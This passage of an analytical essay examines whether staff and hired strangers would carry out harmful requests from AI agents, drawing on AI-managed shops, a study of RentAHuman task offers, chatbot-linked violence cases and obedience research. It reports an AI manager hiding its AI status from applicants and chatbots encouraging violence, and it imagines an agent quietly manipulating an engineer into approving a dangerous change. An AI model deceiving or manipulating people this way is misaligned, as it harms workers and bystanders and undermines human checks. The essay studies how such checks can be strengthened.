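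According to Fortune, Andon Labs legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and promised in its launch post that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The company added, "For now." Staff could therefore ignore Luna without losing their wages, unless somebody at Andon Labs sided with the agent. Most employees have no such promise and may be more careful about annoying an AI supervisor.

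The baristas at the Stockholm café openly corrected their manager, an AI agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. According to Andon Labs' own account of the first weeks, quoted by Willison, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves.

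The baristas knew more about the kitchen than the agent did, and its mistakes were obvious to anyone. They could also laugh at the agent together, which makes it easier for each of them to object the next time. Similarly, some people in the Manitoba experiment thought the robot's demands were a malfunction. This kind of resistance depends on the agent being visibly bad at its job, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. The baristas' objections also came too late to stop the order, because Mona did the buying without needing approval from anyone in the café.

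The San Francisco staff seem to have found Luna, their AI supervisor, easy to disregard. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes an employee who asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its decision, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the same employee announced a trip to a store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a colleague said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity".

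Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* is more negative, quoting employees who called working for an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting". It does not name them, so the Pirate Wires interview is better evidence, though that interview gives only one part-time worker's opinion. Workers may also obey a supervisor they dislike.

Staff sometimes let the agent's arrangements stop them from doing sensible things. In June, two doctors from Beth Israel Deaconess hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy two mugs at the shop while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The doctors exchanged emails with the agent for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. Whoever controls the permissions in a workplace can prevent people from acting, even if those people neither agree with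 nor respect the controller, and this would be more serious in a pharmacy than in a gift shop.

The agent also had powers that Milgram's experimenter lacked when he gave orders by telephone. After Luna saw an employee using a smartphone during a quiet spell, it tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones, according to Moneywise. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC that this felt "dystopian". The experiment by Xu and colleagues with evaluation reports suggests that an agent could put real pressure on staff if it can watch them, write their rules and report violations. Luna put little pressure on staff at Andon Market, partly because it later lost track of the handbook.

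### What the applicants were not told

Luna recruited the staff by posting jobs on Indeed and interviewing applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. According to The Next Web, Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. Its stated reason was that disclosing this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

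The deception, or at least convenient silence, was about the employer's identity and not the work. Someone who took the job without knowing the manager was an AI still knew what serving customers involved. By the same reasoning, someone who learned after being hired that an instruction would injure a person could not excuse following it by saying the job interview had been misleading.

Hiding from applicants that they would be working for an AI system still removed a chance to refuse. Turning down a job is usually easier than leaving one, which can mean losing income and explaining the gap to the next employer. If the people most uneasy about working for an AI system would have dropped out when told, hiding the fact brings more of them into the workforce, where some may object later. Disclosing it would then leave a staff more comfortable with such a manager, and possibly more compliant.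 Disclosure is right because applicants are entitled to know, but a company should not assume that it also makes staff more likely to resist.

### The August dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, at times leaving the shop closed for hours. In a social media post quoted by Pirate Wires, the company wrote that "an AI boss has fired a human employee" and that it knew of no earlier case. In a longer account, the company describes people doing much of the work.

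Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost it from its working memory. It warned the employee and arranged extra training, but took no formal action. People at Andon Labs eventually told it to search for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, as Ynetnews reports, and then parting ways. It also advised having a person break the news in a conversation. The company's staff reviewed the recommendation, agreed and carried it out. Andon Labs acknowledges in its post that the agent "needed a nudge from us".

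The people who told the employee were therefore not strictly obeying Luna, because they had raised the matter themselves. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. Dismissing somebody for repeated lateness is unpleasant, but nothing suggests that it conflicted with their values. The case would be closer to knowing harm if Luna had recommended sacking a reliable employee for, say, complaining about safety, and the reviewers had done it despite thinking it unjust.

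Petersson said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, and Ynetnews reports that managers intervene only in such cases. Yet they stepped in here over a shop that kept opening late, which was neither illegal nor unethical. Checking Luna's decisions clearly had some practical value, because Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. But Luna never made a persistent, well-argued and unjust recommendation, so it is unknown whether the reviewers would have resisted one.

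Andon Labs was candid about its part in the dismissal, but its headline account still attributed the decision to its AI agent. A less candid employer could ask its agent a leading question, act on the answer and tell the employee that the system had decided. Managers could then blame the system, leaving the employee with nobody to argue with. An AI system with harmful aims could benefit from this habit, because staff who are used to saying "the agent decided" may stop noticing when they are making the decision themselves.

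So far, people have probably influenced Andon Labs' agents more than the agents have influenced people. In an earlier experiment in Anthropic's offices, employees talked an agent that ran a small shop into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Luna's shop had lost almost $40,000 after five months, which Petersson blamed partly on lenient management. He also told Inc., as Barmann reports, that companies are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". If he is right, later AI supervisors are likely to be less lenient than the one at Andon Market.

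### Errands for strangers

An AI agent without staff can pay strangers to act for it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 task offers publicly visible on 20 February. The typical pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars.

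Of the 303 offers, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software, and the rest came through the ordinary website. The channel does not show whether an AI agent chose the task, because a person can write a short program that posts offers, and an agent operating a web browser would look like a person. Some accounts seem to have been automated. One posted 20 offers a median of 28 seconds apart, much faster than most people could write them.

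Many of the tasks were trivial or odd. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an agent's request for someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club. Mehta and Deshkumar describe what appears to be the same errand, though they don't mention the Pepsi, as a complete pipeline from software to the physical world. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body," and received 31 applications.

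Two researchers independently judged which offers were abusive. Their agreement scored 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They sorted the abusive offers into six kinds: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, fake engagement on social media, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. The counts for the six kinds add up to 35, or about 12% of all offers. Elsewhere the study reports 51 abusive offers, or about 17%, without explaining the difference.

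Both shares also depend on a broad definition of abuse. The largest group, information gathering, had 12 offers, including seven requests to telephone a public library and one for a photograph of a glacier. Such tasks could be part of something sinister, but the person doing them would have no particular reason to think so.

The number of applications is the best evidence of willingness. A typical offer on the site received 29 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar give figures for five of the plainly fraudulent offers, and four of them received more than 29: 87 for opening accounts in bulk, 79 for help with a login check, 72 for posing as somebody else at work and 35 for financial accounts. The fifth received eight. Applicants for some of these jobs could see from the description that something was wrong. One advertisement, for example, demanded discretion and confidentiality at all times.

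These figures do not show that the applicants would have done the work. Applying is free, and some people probably apply for every offer on such a site without reading it carefully. Very few seem to have had the chance to do the work. Only 37 of the 303 offers were marked as completed, and 35 of those listed no hired worker. When one of the researchers did a harmless task and sent proof, nobody accepted the application or paid.

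The applicants also did not know that they might be working for a machine. The site labelled 300 of the 303 offers as coming from a human, including every one that arrived through a software channel. The study therefore cannot show whether people would do something wrong more or less readily for an AI system than for a person, but it suggests that the question may not matter much when money is involved. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site where people hire people, involved abuse. People were willing to do dubious work for strangers long before AI agents existed, and an agent with a payment card can hire them too.

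Strangers cannot do everything staff can. Someone hired for $25 could photograph the factory or deliver a parcel to it, but could not approve a change to the robots' software. The engineer can, so a harmful agent would need her access to make such a change. But she also knows what the software does, who works near the robots and which requests are unusual, so an agent could hide its purpose more easily from a stranger than from her.

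The website could also screen out harmful offers for its workers. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that together flagged 52 offers, only one of them harmless. They wrote the rules after labelling the offers, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and a careful poster could reword an advertisement to avoid them. But blocking the crudest requests would at least spare workers from having to recognise each one alone.

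### Innocent agents and accomplices

The law also distinguishes between people who know what they are doing and people who do not. Krook, writing mainly about English law, explains that someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime may be an innocent agent. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but his wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

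An accomplice, by contrast, intentionally helps or encourages someone else to commit a crime, and knows the facts that make it one. The law can punish an accomplice as if he had committed the crime himself. Someone who knowingly carries out the criminal act is the principal offender. The criminal liability of a person hired by an AI agent therefore depends almost entirely on what he knew and intended. A driver who delivers a locked box is probably innocent, unless he has read the message explaining what is in it.

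An AI agent cannot be guilty under current law, because it is not a legal person and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind. Krook points out that a court can still convict the person who did the act, even if it can convict nobody for requesting it. "The agent told me to" would therefore be no defence for the engineer if she knew that the robots would injure somebody.

People who suspect the truth and avoid finding out are harder to classify. Krook thinks that a "don't ask questions" attitude might count as wilful ignorance, which courts can treat much like knowledge. The engineer who has reason to distrust a change and approves it without looking is in a similar position. But suspicion alone does not make somebody an accomplice. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled that foreseeing another person's possible crime is evidence of an intention to help with it, but is not the same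 as having that intention. Krook relies on an older decision that set a lower standard for liability.

It is hard to hold anyone liable when an agent divides a plan into errands that each look lawful. If a human user intended the crime, prosecutors can charge that user. But if the agent went beyond what its user wanted, possibly nobody is guilty, because the user intended no crime and the workers knew of none. Krook proposes closing this gap partly by making users and workers strictly liable, without proof of intention, when they take risks that are common knowledge.

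For workers that seems too harsh. It would give people a reason to ask questions before accepting a strange errand, but it would also punish some who asked and were told a convincing lie. An employer can investigate more easily, since it can read the agent's messages to all its staff and see how the separate tasks fit together. Krook would make AI developers liable as well, through corporate governance rules and offences covering public harm. A similar duty on the companies that deploy agents would put more of the burden on those who can see the whole plan.

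### Encouragement from a chatbot

No job or payment was involved in the cases where a person came closest to violence after talking to an AI system. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man in England who had long conversations in 2021 with a companion he created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said he meant to kill the Queen, it called this very wise, and it later assured him that he could succeed. Police found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge found that he acted partly because the chatbot encouraged him.

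Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which mostly agreed with whatever he said. His case therefore shows a chatbot strengthening a person's existing intention rather than recruiting him for its own purpose.

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in a US federal court over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. The complaint alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, led Jonathan to believe that it was conscious and in love with him, and gave him missions. It says that on one mission he went, armed with knives, to a place near Miami's airport to intercept a truck, which never came. He killed himself a few days later. Google has responded that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that it told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

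The complaint is one side's account, and a few messages chosen from weeks of conversation can mislead in either direction. Even if every allegation is true, Jonathan Gavalas would be hard to classify as a willing intermediary. He would have known that attacking a truck could hurt people, but he would have been losing touch with reality and acting on a false story about what the truck carried and why it mattered. His case is a much stronger reason to judge the product severely than to expect that a healthy employee would injure a colleague because an AI agent suggested it.

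Staff also have protections that an isolated user lacks. The engineer can ask a colleague whether a request makes sense, or test the change on a robot in an empty room. Her employer can read the agent's messages and switch the agent off. She goes home to people outside the project who would be alarmed to hear that an AI system had sworn her to secrecy. An employee who works alone from home and talks to the agent far more than to any colleague would have fewer of these protections. A company with many such employees has a practical reason to make sure each of them regularly discusses the agent's requests with another person.

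### Changing an opinion and winning consent

Cases that reach a court are rare and extreme, so they cannot show how persuasive AI systems are with ordinary people. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, an AI that gave brief reasons influenced people's answers to moral dilemmas, but nobody had to act on those answers.

Persuading someone to donate would be stronger evidence of influence than changing their answer, because donors give up their own money. But most people already approve of giving to charity. An AI system raising money would have to overcome reluctance to spend, and perhaps inertia, while an agent seeking approval for a dangerous change would have to overcome the engineer's belief that injuring people is wrong.

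An AI agent at work could argue its case openly when it asked an engineer for approval, or it could slip remarks that safety margins are excessive into months of routine messages. The open argument is the easier threat for a company to handle, because it leaves a record and the engineer can show it to a colleague who has not spent an hour reading the agent's replies.

Slower influence would be harder to spot. An agent could earn the engineer's trust by helping her reliably for a year without ever mentioning safety margins. She might then approve a change because the agent asked for it, regardless of how good its arguments were.

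Changing an opinion is also a much smaller step than agreeing to harm someone. People may change their minds about an economic policy because they never cared much about it, but few are so weakly opposed to maiming colleagues. The engineer might accept the agent's argument for running the robots faster and still reject a change that keeps their arms moving near people.

People can also comply with a request without being persuaded. Milgram's obedient participants often kept objecting to the shocks while they gave them, and the continuous cheaters Reeck and Ariely studied still thought cheating was wrong. An agent might therefore fail to persuade the engineer but still get her approval if her manager wanted the change released that afternoon. An experiment that measured only her opinion would record the failed persuasion but miss the approval.

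## What makes staff refuse: hospitals, cockpits and armed forces

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported that 21 of 22 hospital nurses began to give a patient an overdose because an unknown doctor ordered it by telephone. When Rank and Jacobson telephoned a similar order to 18 nurses for a study published in 1977, only two prepared the drug. Both groups were working on real wards, so the difference suggests that an employer can do a lot to make refusal more likely, although it is harder to work out what the employer should change.

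### Two orders by telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the first experiment. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and asked each one to look for a drug called Astroten. He told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. He said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give drugs on a telephoned order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. The pills were sugar, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient took one.

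The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. A company would therefore learn little by asking its engineers whether they would reject a dangerous change.

Most of the nurses who complied probably did not think they were doing harm. In interviews afterwards, about half said they had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and were seriously annoyed by refusals. The nurses knew enough to question the dose, since the label was in front of them, but few seem to have felt the conflict with their own values that defines obedience. They resembled an engineer who approves an AI agent's change because the agent is usually right.

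Rank and Jacobson's study was a conceptual replication under different conditions.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor none of the nurses had met | A real doctor whose name they knew |
| Drug | Invented, so unfamiliar | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Free to consult |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

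Chance does not explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at about 77% to nearly 100% for Hofling's nurses and 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. But the drug, the use of a known doctor's name and the chance to consult colleagues all changed at once, so nobody can tell from these results how much each contributed. A known doctor's name should, if anything, have made the order more convincing, so the drug and the colleagues are more likely explanations. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can recognise the danger without help, and one who is unsure can ask somebody. The hospitals also differed, and nursing may have changed between the two studies.

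Having colleagues nearby is not always enough to make staff refuse. Simply Psychology also describes a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, published in 2020, in which 48 hospital teams tried to resuscitate a child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug for the heart's rhythm, and 24 of the teams followed the order. Team members could talk to one another, but the senior doctor was part of the conversation. Teams complied more often when the doctor behaved more hierarchically and when team members were poor at challenging each other. An engineer who wants a second opinion on an AI agent's request might do better to ask for it somewhere the agent cannot answer first.

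### A voice claiming to be the police

*McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 2009) concerns a man who called American fast-food restaurants between 1994 and 2004, posed as a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. He succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's alone.

In April 2004 the caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager in Mount Washington, Kentucky, that one of her staff had stolen a purse. He had her take an 18-year-old employee's clothes and telephone. The young woman remained in the office for more than three hours, although she kept objecting and asking to leave. The caller wanted a man to watch her, so Summers fetched a cook, Jason Bradley. Bradley spoke to the caller, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller then asked for Summers's fiancé, who followed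 his instructions for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. The call ended only after Summers brought in a maintenance worker, Tom Simms, who realised with several colleagues that it was a fraud.

Summers was wrong about who was on the telephone, and she learned of the assault only later. But she could see that an employee was naked, distressed and asking to go home, so she knew enough to refuse the search. The expert witnesses agreed that such things happened because of a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority. The evidence does not establish this, because nobody counted the managers who hung up. The calls show that a voice alone can get some people to obey, but without that count there is no rate of obedience to compare with the 22.5% in Milgram's telephone version.

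A caller who can keep dialling can succeed even if most people refuse. Bradley's refusal kept him out of the crime but did not help the victim, because he told only the person who was already obeying the caller, and the caller then asked for someone else. A refusal protects the victim only if nobody else will do the job or the person who refuses also raises the alarm.

Simms and his colleagues had not been involved earlier. A similar call to a Florida grocery store ended when another manager walked into the office to fetch some keys. People who arrive late may see the problem sooner because they have not agreed to the earlier, smaller steps and have nothing to justify. A company could therefore have someone who has not worked with the AI agent review a sample of its recent requests.

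It is less clear how much a warning would have helped. The Kentucky Court of Appeals found evidence that McDonald's had known about the hoaxes and consciously decided not to warn or train its restaurant staff, and that warnings or training would have prevented further hoaxes. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company says that it had sent out guidance several times and that the operations manual in every American restaurant already forbade such searches. An assistant manager working the evening rush may not be aware of a rule in a manual. The jury awarded the victim about $6.1 million, and the court upheld the award.

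### A reason and five cents

Experiments can vary conditions separately, which the hospital studies did not do. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) looked for conditions under which more people would refuse, because only 27 of about 800 volunteers in her earlier work had disobeyed her. She tested 180 people in pairs, who took turns giving each other real shocks on orders they could refuse. She and Le later reused this procedure.

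Half the participants heard that the study would help to interpret activity in the part of the brain that controls movement. They refused an average of 20.4% of the orders to give a shock, while those given no reason for the orders refused 43.3%. Money had a similar effect. Participants who earned €0.05 per shock refused 25.1% of the orders, while those who earned nothing extra refused 45.4%.

The reason was dull and the payment tiny, yet each roughly halved the rate of refusal. An AI agent would normally give some reason for a request, and a bonus for output would reward the engineer for approving it. The company could easily remove the bonus. It could hardly stop the agent from giving reasons, because staff need them to judge the request, but it could have someone else check whether they are true.

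People who felt more responsible refused more often (r = 0.30), as did those who felt worse about the shocks. These correlations are modest, and participants described their feelings after they had decided. As in the later study with Le, Caspar found no sign that people who identified with the experimenter refused less. But people obeyed more readily when they were given a reason and the orders seemed to serve a purpose, which does fit engaged followership. Of the 70 people who said they had not chosen to disobey, 31 mentioned science and 31 mentioned respect for authority, and some gave both reasons.

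Letting participants make some choices also seems to have reduced refusal. In some versions, they had a separate set of trials in which they could decide whether to give each shock. In those versions, they refused fewer of the experimenter's orders, and some said this freedom made the orders easier to accept. An engineer who sets her own hours and chooses her own tools might feel independent enough not to object to giving one approval.

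The second person in each pair also tended to refuse about as often as the first (r = 0.51). The first person's refusals may have encouraged the second to refuse. But the second person had just been the first one's victim, so they may instead have been returning leniency, or have felt entitled to give back as many shocks as they had received.

### Training people to speak up

On 27 March 1977 a KLM captain at Tenerife airport began his take-off in fog, without clearance, while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had cleared the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it had, and nobody in the cockpit challenged him again. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines later developed crew resource management, which teaches junior crew members to state their concerns plainly and captains to listen. One technique is the two-challenge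 rule, under which someone whose concern gets no proper answer raises it again and, if that fails, takes over or calls for help.

Flying has become much safer since then, but crashes are rare, and aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Accident figures therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the training. Medical researchers borrowed the idea and tested it more directly, mostly in simulations.

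*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) searched almost 9,000 records and found 14 attempts to help healthcare staff speak up or feel safe doing so. The results were mixed. Two attempts used workshops and simulated operations to teach anaesthetists to challenge colleagues. In Pian-Smith and colleagues' study, participants improved, but less than the researchers had expected of people who knew they would have chances to speak up. Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant change, and only 25% of their participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist.

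Other results in the review depend on what the researchers measured. After one course, 78% of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority, but the Hofling questionnaire shows that such beliefs may be a poor guide to behaviour. The hospital also investigated far fewer near misses and serious incidents afterwards, but this is ambiguous because staff who had learned to speak up should report more near misses. Better evidence comes from a simulated resuscitation, in which people who had taken Thomas and colleagues' course asked more questions and were more assertive than a control group. An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, likewise lists two studies in which young doctors spoke up more after training and three which found only that more participants felt able to speak up.

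Training can also fade or fail within weeks. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) put 59 trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics in a simulated emergency about two weeks after they had practised speaking up in class. An actor playing a senior doctor kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while the simulated patient's condition became dangerous. Beforehand, half the students had written about the harm that following a wrong instruction could do and how they would prevent it. Violato and colleagues hoped this would make them see themselves as people who speak up, so that staying silent would feel inconsistent.

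Simply Psychology reports that 38 of the 59 challenged the doctor directly, and that the writing task made no significant difference. Students challenged him more often when an actor playing the patient's sister was present, distraught and asking questions. The researchers had added her as a distraction and expected fewer challenges. Perhaps she made the danger harder to ignore. If so, a company might help the engineer more by having someone from the factory floor attend safety reviews than by giving her another course.

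Rank can silence people even when they know that someone is only playing a senior role. In *Facing hierarchy*, trainee doctors took part in a simulation in which a supervisor, played by a more senior trainee, backed a wrong decision. One participant knew her but still did not challenge her, explaining afterwards that "she's a staff". The participant was responding to her role, and an AI agent can also have a role.

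Training usually takes no more than a few hours per person, so even a small effect would justify it. But it puts the burden of speaking up on the junior person. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* concludes that programmes must also teach people to listen when they are challenged. At the factory, this would mean training the manager who gets the engineer's complaint.

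### Authority to stop the work

Some employers let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who spots a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix it before the car reaches the next station. Pulling the cord is part of doing the job correctly, so workers can refuse without confronting anyone. Milgram's participants seem to have found confrontation very hard.

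The right to stop work helps only people who recognise the danger. Before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, which killed 11 people, the policies of both BP and the rig's owner allowed any worker to stop work. A pressure test that day clearly indicated that the well was not sealed, but the crew convinced themselves that the result had a harmless explanation and carried on. An engineer could make the same mistake if an AI agent offered a plausible explanation for a bad test result.

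The other obstacle is cost. A stopped assembly line can restart within minutes, but an idle rig might lose about a million dollars a day, and workers know this. At the factory, a halt should cost little because the robots can keep running the old software while somebody examines the change. The company could make a halt easier still by giving people on the factory floor the same right as the engineer, since they would be standing next to the robots' arms.

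### Two keys and a named person

In American missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This prevents a lone officer from launching a missile, but it does not make either officer more likely to refuse a valid order, and the air force trains both to carry one out. A company that required two engineers to approve each change might similarly stop one who had taken a bribe, but not two who trusted the agent.

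A second check also tends to weaken when people are busy. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* reports that nurses usually verified doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped this on busy wards and fell back on routine. A two-person rule therefore requires enough staff to follow it on busy days. The second person should also look at the change before hearing the first one's opinion, so that the two judgements are independent.

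Everyone involved may also expect somebody else to object, and naming one responsible person addresses this weakness. Krackow and Blass found in 1995 that nurses who had defied a doctor's inappropriate order felt more personally responsible than those who had obeyed, according to the video publisher JoVE. But defying the order may have made them feel more responsible, so this does not prove that making people responsible causes them to refuse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a safety lead helped teams of AI agents act more safely.

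Responsibility can also make people defensive. The nurses in the grounded-theory study worried about lawsuits and their standing at work. They checked orders more carefully as a result, but also kept records partly to protect themselves and tended to conceal mistakes. An engineer who expected to lose her job over one bad approval might reject more of the agent's changes, but would also have a reason to hide an approval she regretted. The company would do better to hold her responsible for checking each change properly, and to treat promptly reporting her own mistakes as part of that responsibility.

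When only one person is responsible for a decision, only that person has to be won over. For the few changes that could injure someone, the two arrangements work best together, so that one engineer answers for the decision and another can block it.

### The duty to disobey

Armed forces depend on obedience more than companies do, yet many require soldiers to refuse some orders. German soldiers must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. Under American military law, soldiers must presume that an order is lawful and bear the risk if they wrongly disobey it, unless the order is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

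The exception has consequences for those who obey. In 1971 an American court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, although he said he had been following orders. Some of the soldiers with him had refused to shoot but, like the cook in Kentucky, did not stop the crime. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, did more than a duty to refuse would have required. He landed between American troops and a group of villagers, helped to get the villagers out, and reported the killing to his superiors, who then ordered a halt.

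Nobody can ethically test such training by ordering soldiers to shoot civilians, so evidence of its effect will always be indirect. Classroom exercises can show whether soldiers recognise an unlawful order, but the Hofling nurses and Milgram's participants show that people can know a rule and not act on it.

The law also helps mainly in obvious cases. A soldier has minutes to decide, often knows less than the officer giving the order, and risks punishment for a wrong guess. The engineer's decision is easier, because a change that keeps a robot's arms moving when somebody steps within reach is obviously harmful. A company could write into her job description that she must reject any such change, whoever asks for it. She could then refuse by citing the rule, without accusing the agent or her manager of anything. The law might not protect her if the company punished her anyway.

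### How many people have to agree

The number of people needed to carry out a harmful plan can matter more than how obedient each of them is. Suppose an act requires five people to agree, and each has a 65% chance of complying, the rate in the standard version of Milgram's experiment. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is 0.65 to the fifth power, or about 12%.

Now suppose a second company has 20 people who could each carry out the act alone, and each would comply only 10% of the time. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.90^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 88%. This company's staff are much more principled than the first's, but it is in far more danger. It could reduce that danger without changing anyone's character by restricting access. If only three people could carry out the act, the chance that at least one would agree would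 fall to 1 − 0.90^3, or about 27%.

These results assume that each person decides independently, which colleagues seldom do. They may have heard the same explanation from the agent or take their lead from the same manager. In a simple model, everyone makes the same choice in a share *c* of cases and decides independently in the rest. If each person complies with probability *p*, the chance that five people all comply is *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^5, and the chance that at least one of 20 complies is *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^20).

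| How often everyone makes the same choice | All five comply (65% each) | At least one of 20 complies (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 88% |
| Half the time | 38% | 49% |
| Always | 65% | 10% |

Shared influences therefore weaken a rule that requires five approvals, because five people who think alike are little better than one. They make a company safer when the agent needs only one of 20 people to agree, because if one refuses, the others probably will too. A company that relies on five approvals should choose people from different teams and hide their answers from each other until all have decided.

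The rule also determines whether it matters that people copy a refusal. Where all five must agree, the first refusal blocks the act whether or not others copy it. Copied approvals, however, make the act more likely. If each person independently complies 65% of the time, the act goes through about 12% of the time. If the first person complies 65% of the time and each approval makes the next person more willing, with chances of 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%, it goes through about 30% of the time.

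When an agent needs only one of 20 people to comply, publicising refusals can help a great deal. Suppose it asks them one after another, and each has a 10% chance of complying until somebody refuses. If news of the first person's refusal cuts everyone else's chance to 5%, the probability that somebody complies is 66%. If it cuts their chance to 1%, the probability is 26%. These reductions are invented, and Burger's repeat of Milgram's work suggests that one colleague's refusal may have little effect. But Haslam and colleagues found that peers who refused sharply lowered obedience in Milgram's experiments, and there is little risk in a company telling staff that someone has turned a request down. If Bradley had told the whole kitchen that he had refused, others might have ended the call sooner.

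Adding approvers could backfire if sharing a decision made each of them careless. One person who complies 65% of the time is safer than two only if sharing the decision raises each person's compliance above 81%, since 0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.65. With five people, it would have to rise above 92%. Compliance that high seems unlikely for a change that would plainly injure somebody, but staff would approve routine requests they hardly read even more often than that.

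### When refusing is the mistake

Every arrangement that makes refusal easier will also lead staff to refuse some harmless requests. A nurse who refuses a correct but unusual dose may leave the patient in pain or cause worse harm. An engineer who rejects a genuine repair to a faulty sensor leaves the fault in place.

Even a low error rate produces many wrong refusals when most requests are harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI agent proposes 10,000 changes a year, of which ten are harmful. One hundred of the changes, including all ten harmful ones, affect the robots' safety functions. Each approver has a 35% chance of rejecting a harmful change and a 2% chance of rejecting a harmless one, independently of the other approvers, and any rejection blocks the change.

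| Rule | Harmful changes blocked (of 10) | Harmless changes blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| One approver for every change | 3.5 | 200 |
| Five approvers for every change | 8.8 | 960 |
| Five approvers for safety functions, one for the rest | 8.8 | 207 |

Requiring five approvals for every change would stop most of the harmful ones but also block nearly a tenth of the agent's useful work. Staff would soon face pressure to read less carefully, and the protection would disappear. Requiring the extra approvals only for changes to safety functions gives the same protection, with only seven more wrongful refusals than a single approver would cause. This depends on sorting the changes correctly, so the company shouldn't let the agent decide which of its own changes affect safety.

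The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on how quickly someone can correct it. A resuscitation team may have only seconds, so it needs members who can recognise a wrong drug themselves. The engineer usually has until the next day, so she can put a change on hold, ask a colleague who has not been dealing with the agent, and release the change if she was wrong. She will be more willing to hold the next doubtful change if her manager treats the delay as a normal part of her work than if she has to apologise for it.

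## Protecting refusal inside AI companies

When a manager punishes refusal, an employee has to rely on the law. Suppose the engineer leaves the factory for a San Francisco company that trains AI models, where an AI agent plans the releases. The agent tells her to publish a new model before anyone has done the risk assessment that the company's safety rules require. Her manager trusts the agent's schedule and tells her to go ahead. She could report the problem to someone who can stop the release, and she could also refuse to publish the model. New state laws on advanced AI in California and Illinois protect reporting but have no clause on refusing, and New York's covers neither. Her right to refuse therefore depends on older employment laws, which differ a lot between states.

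### Reporting under SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting either a breach of the Act's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

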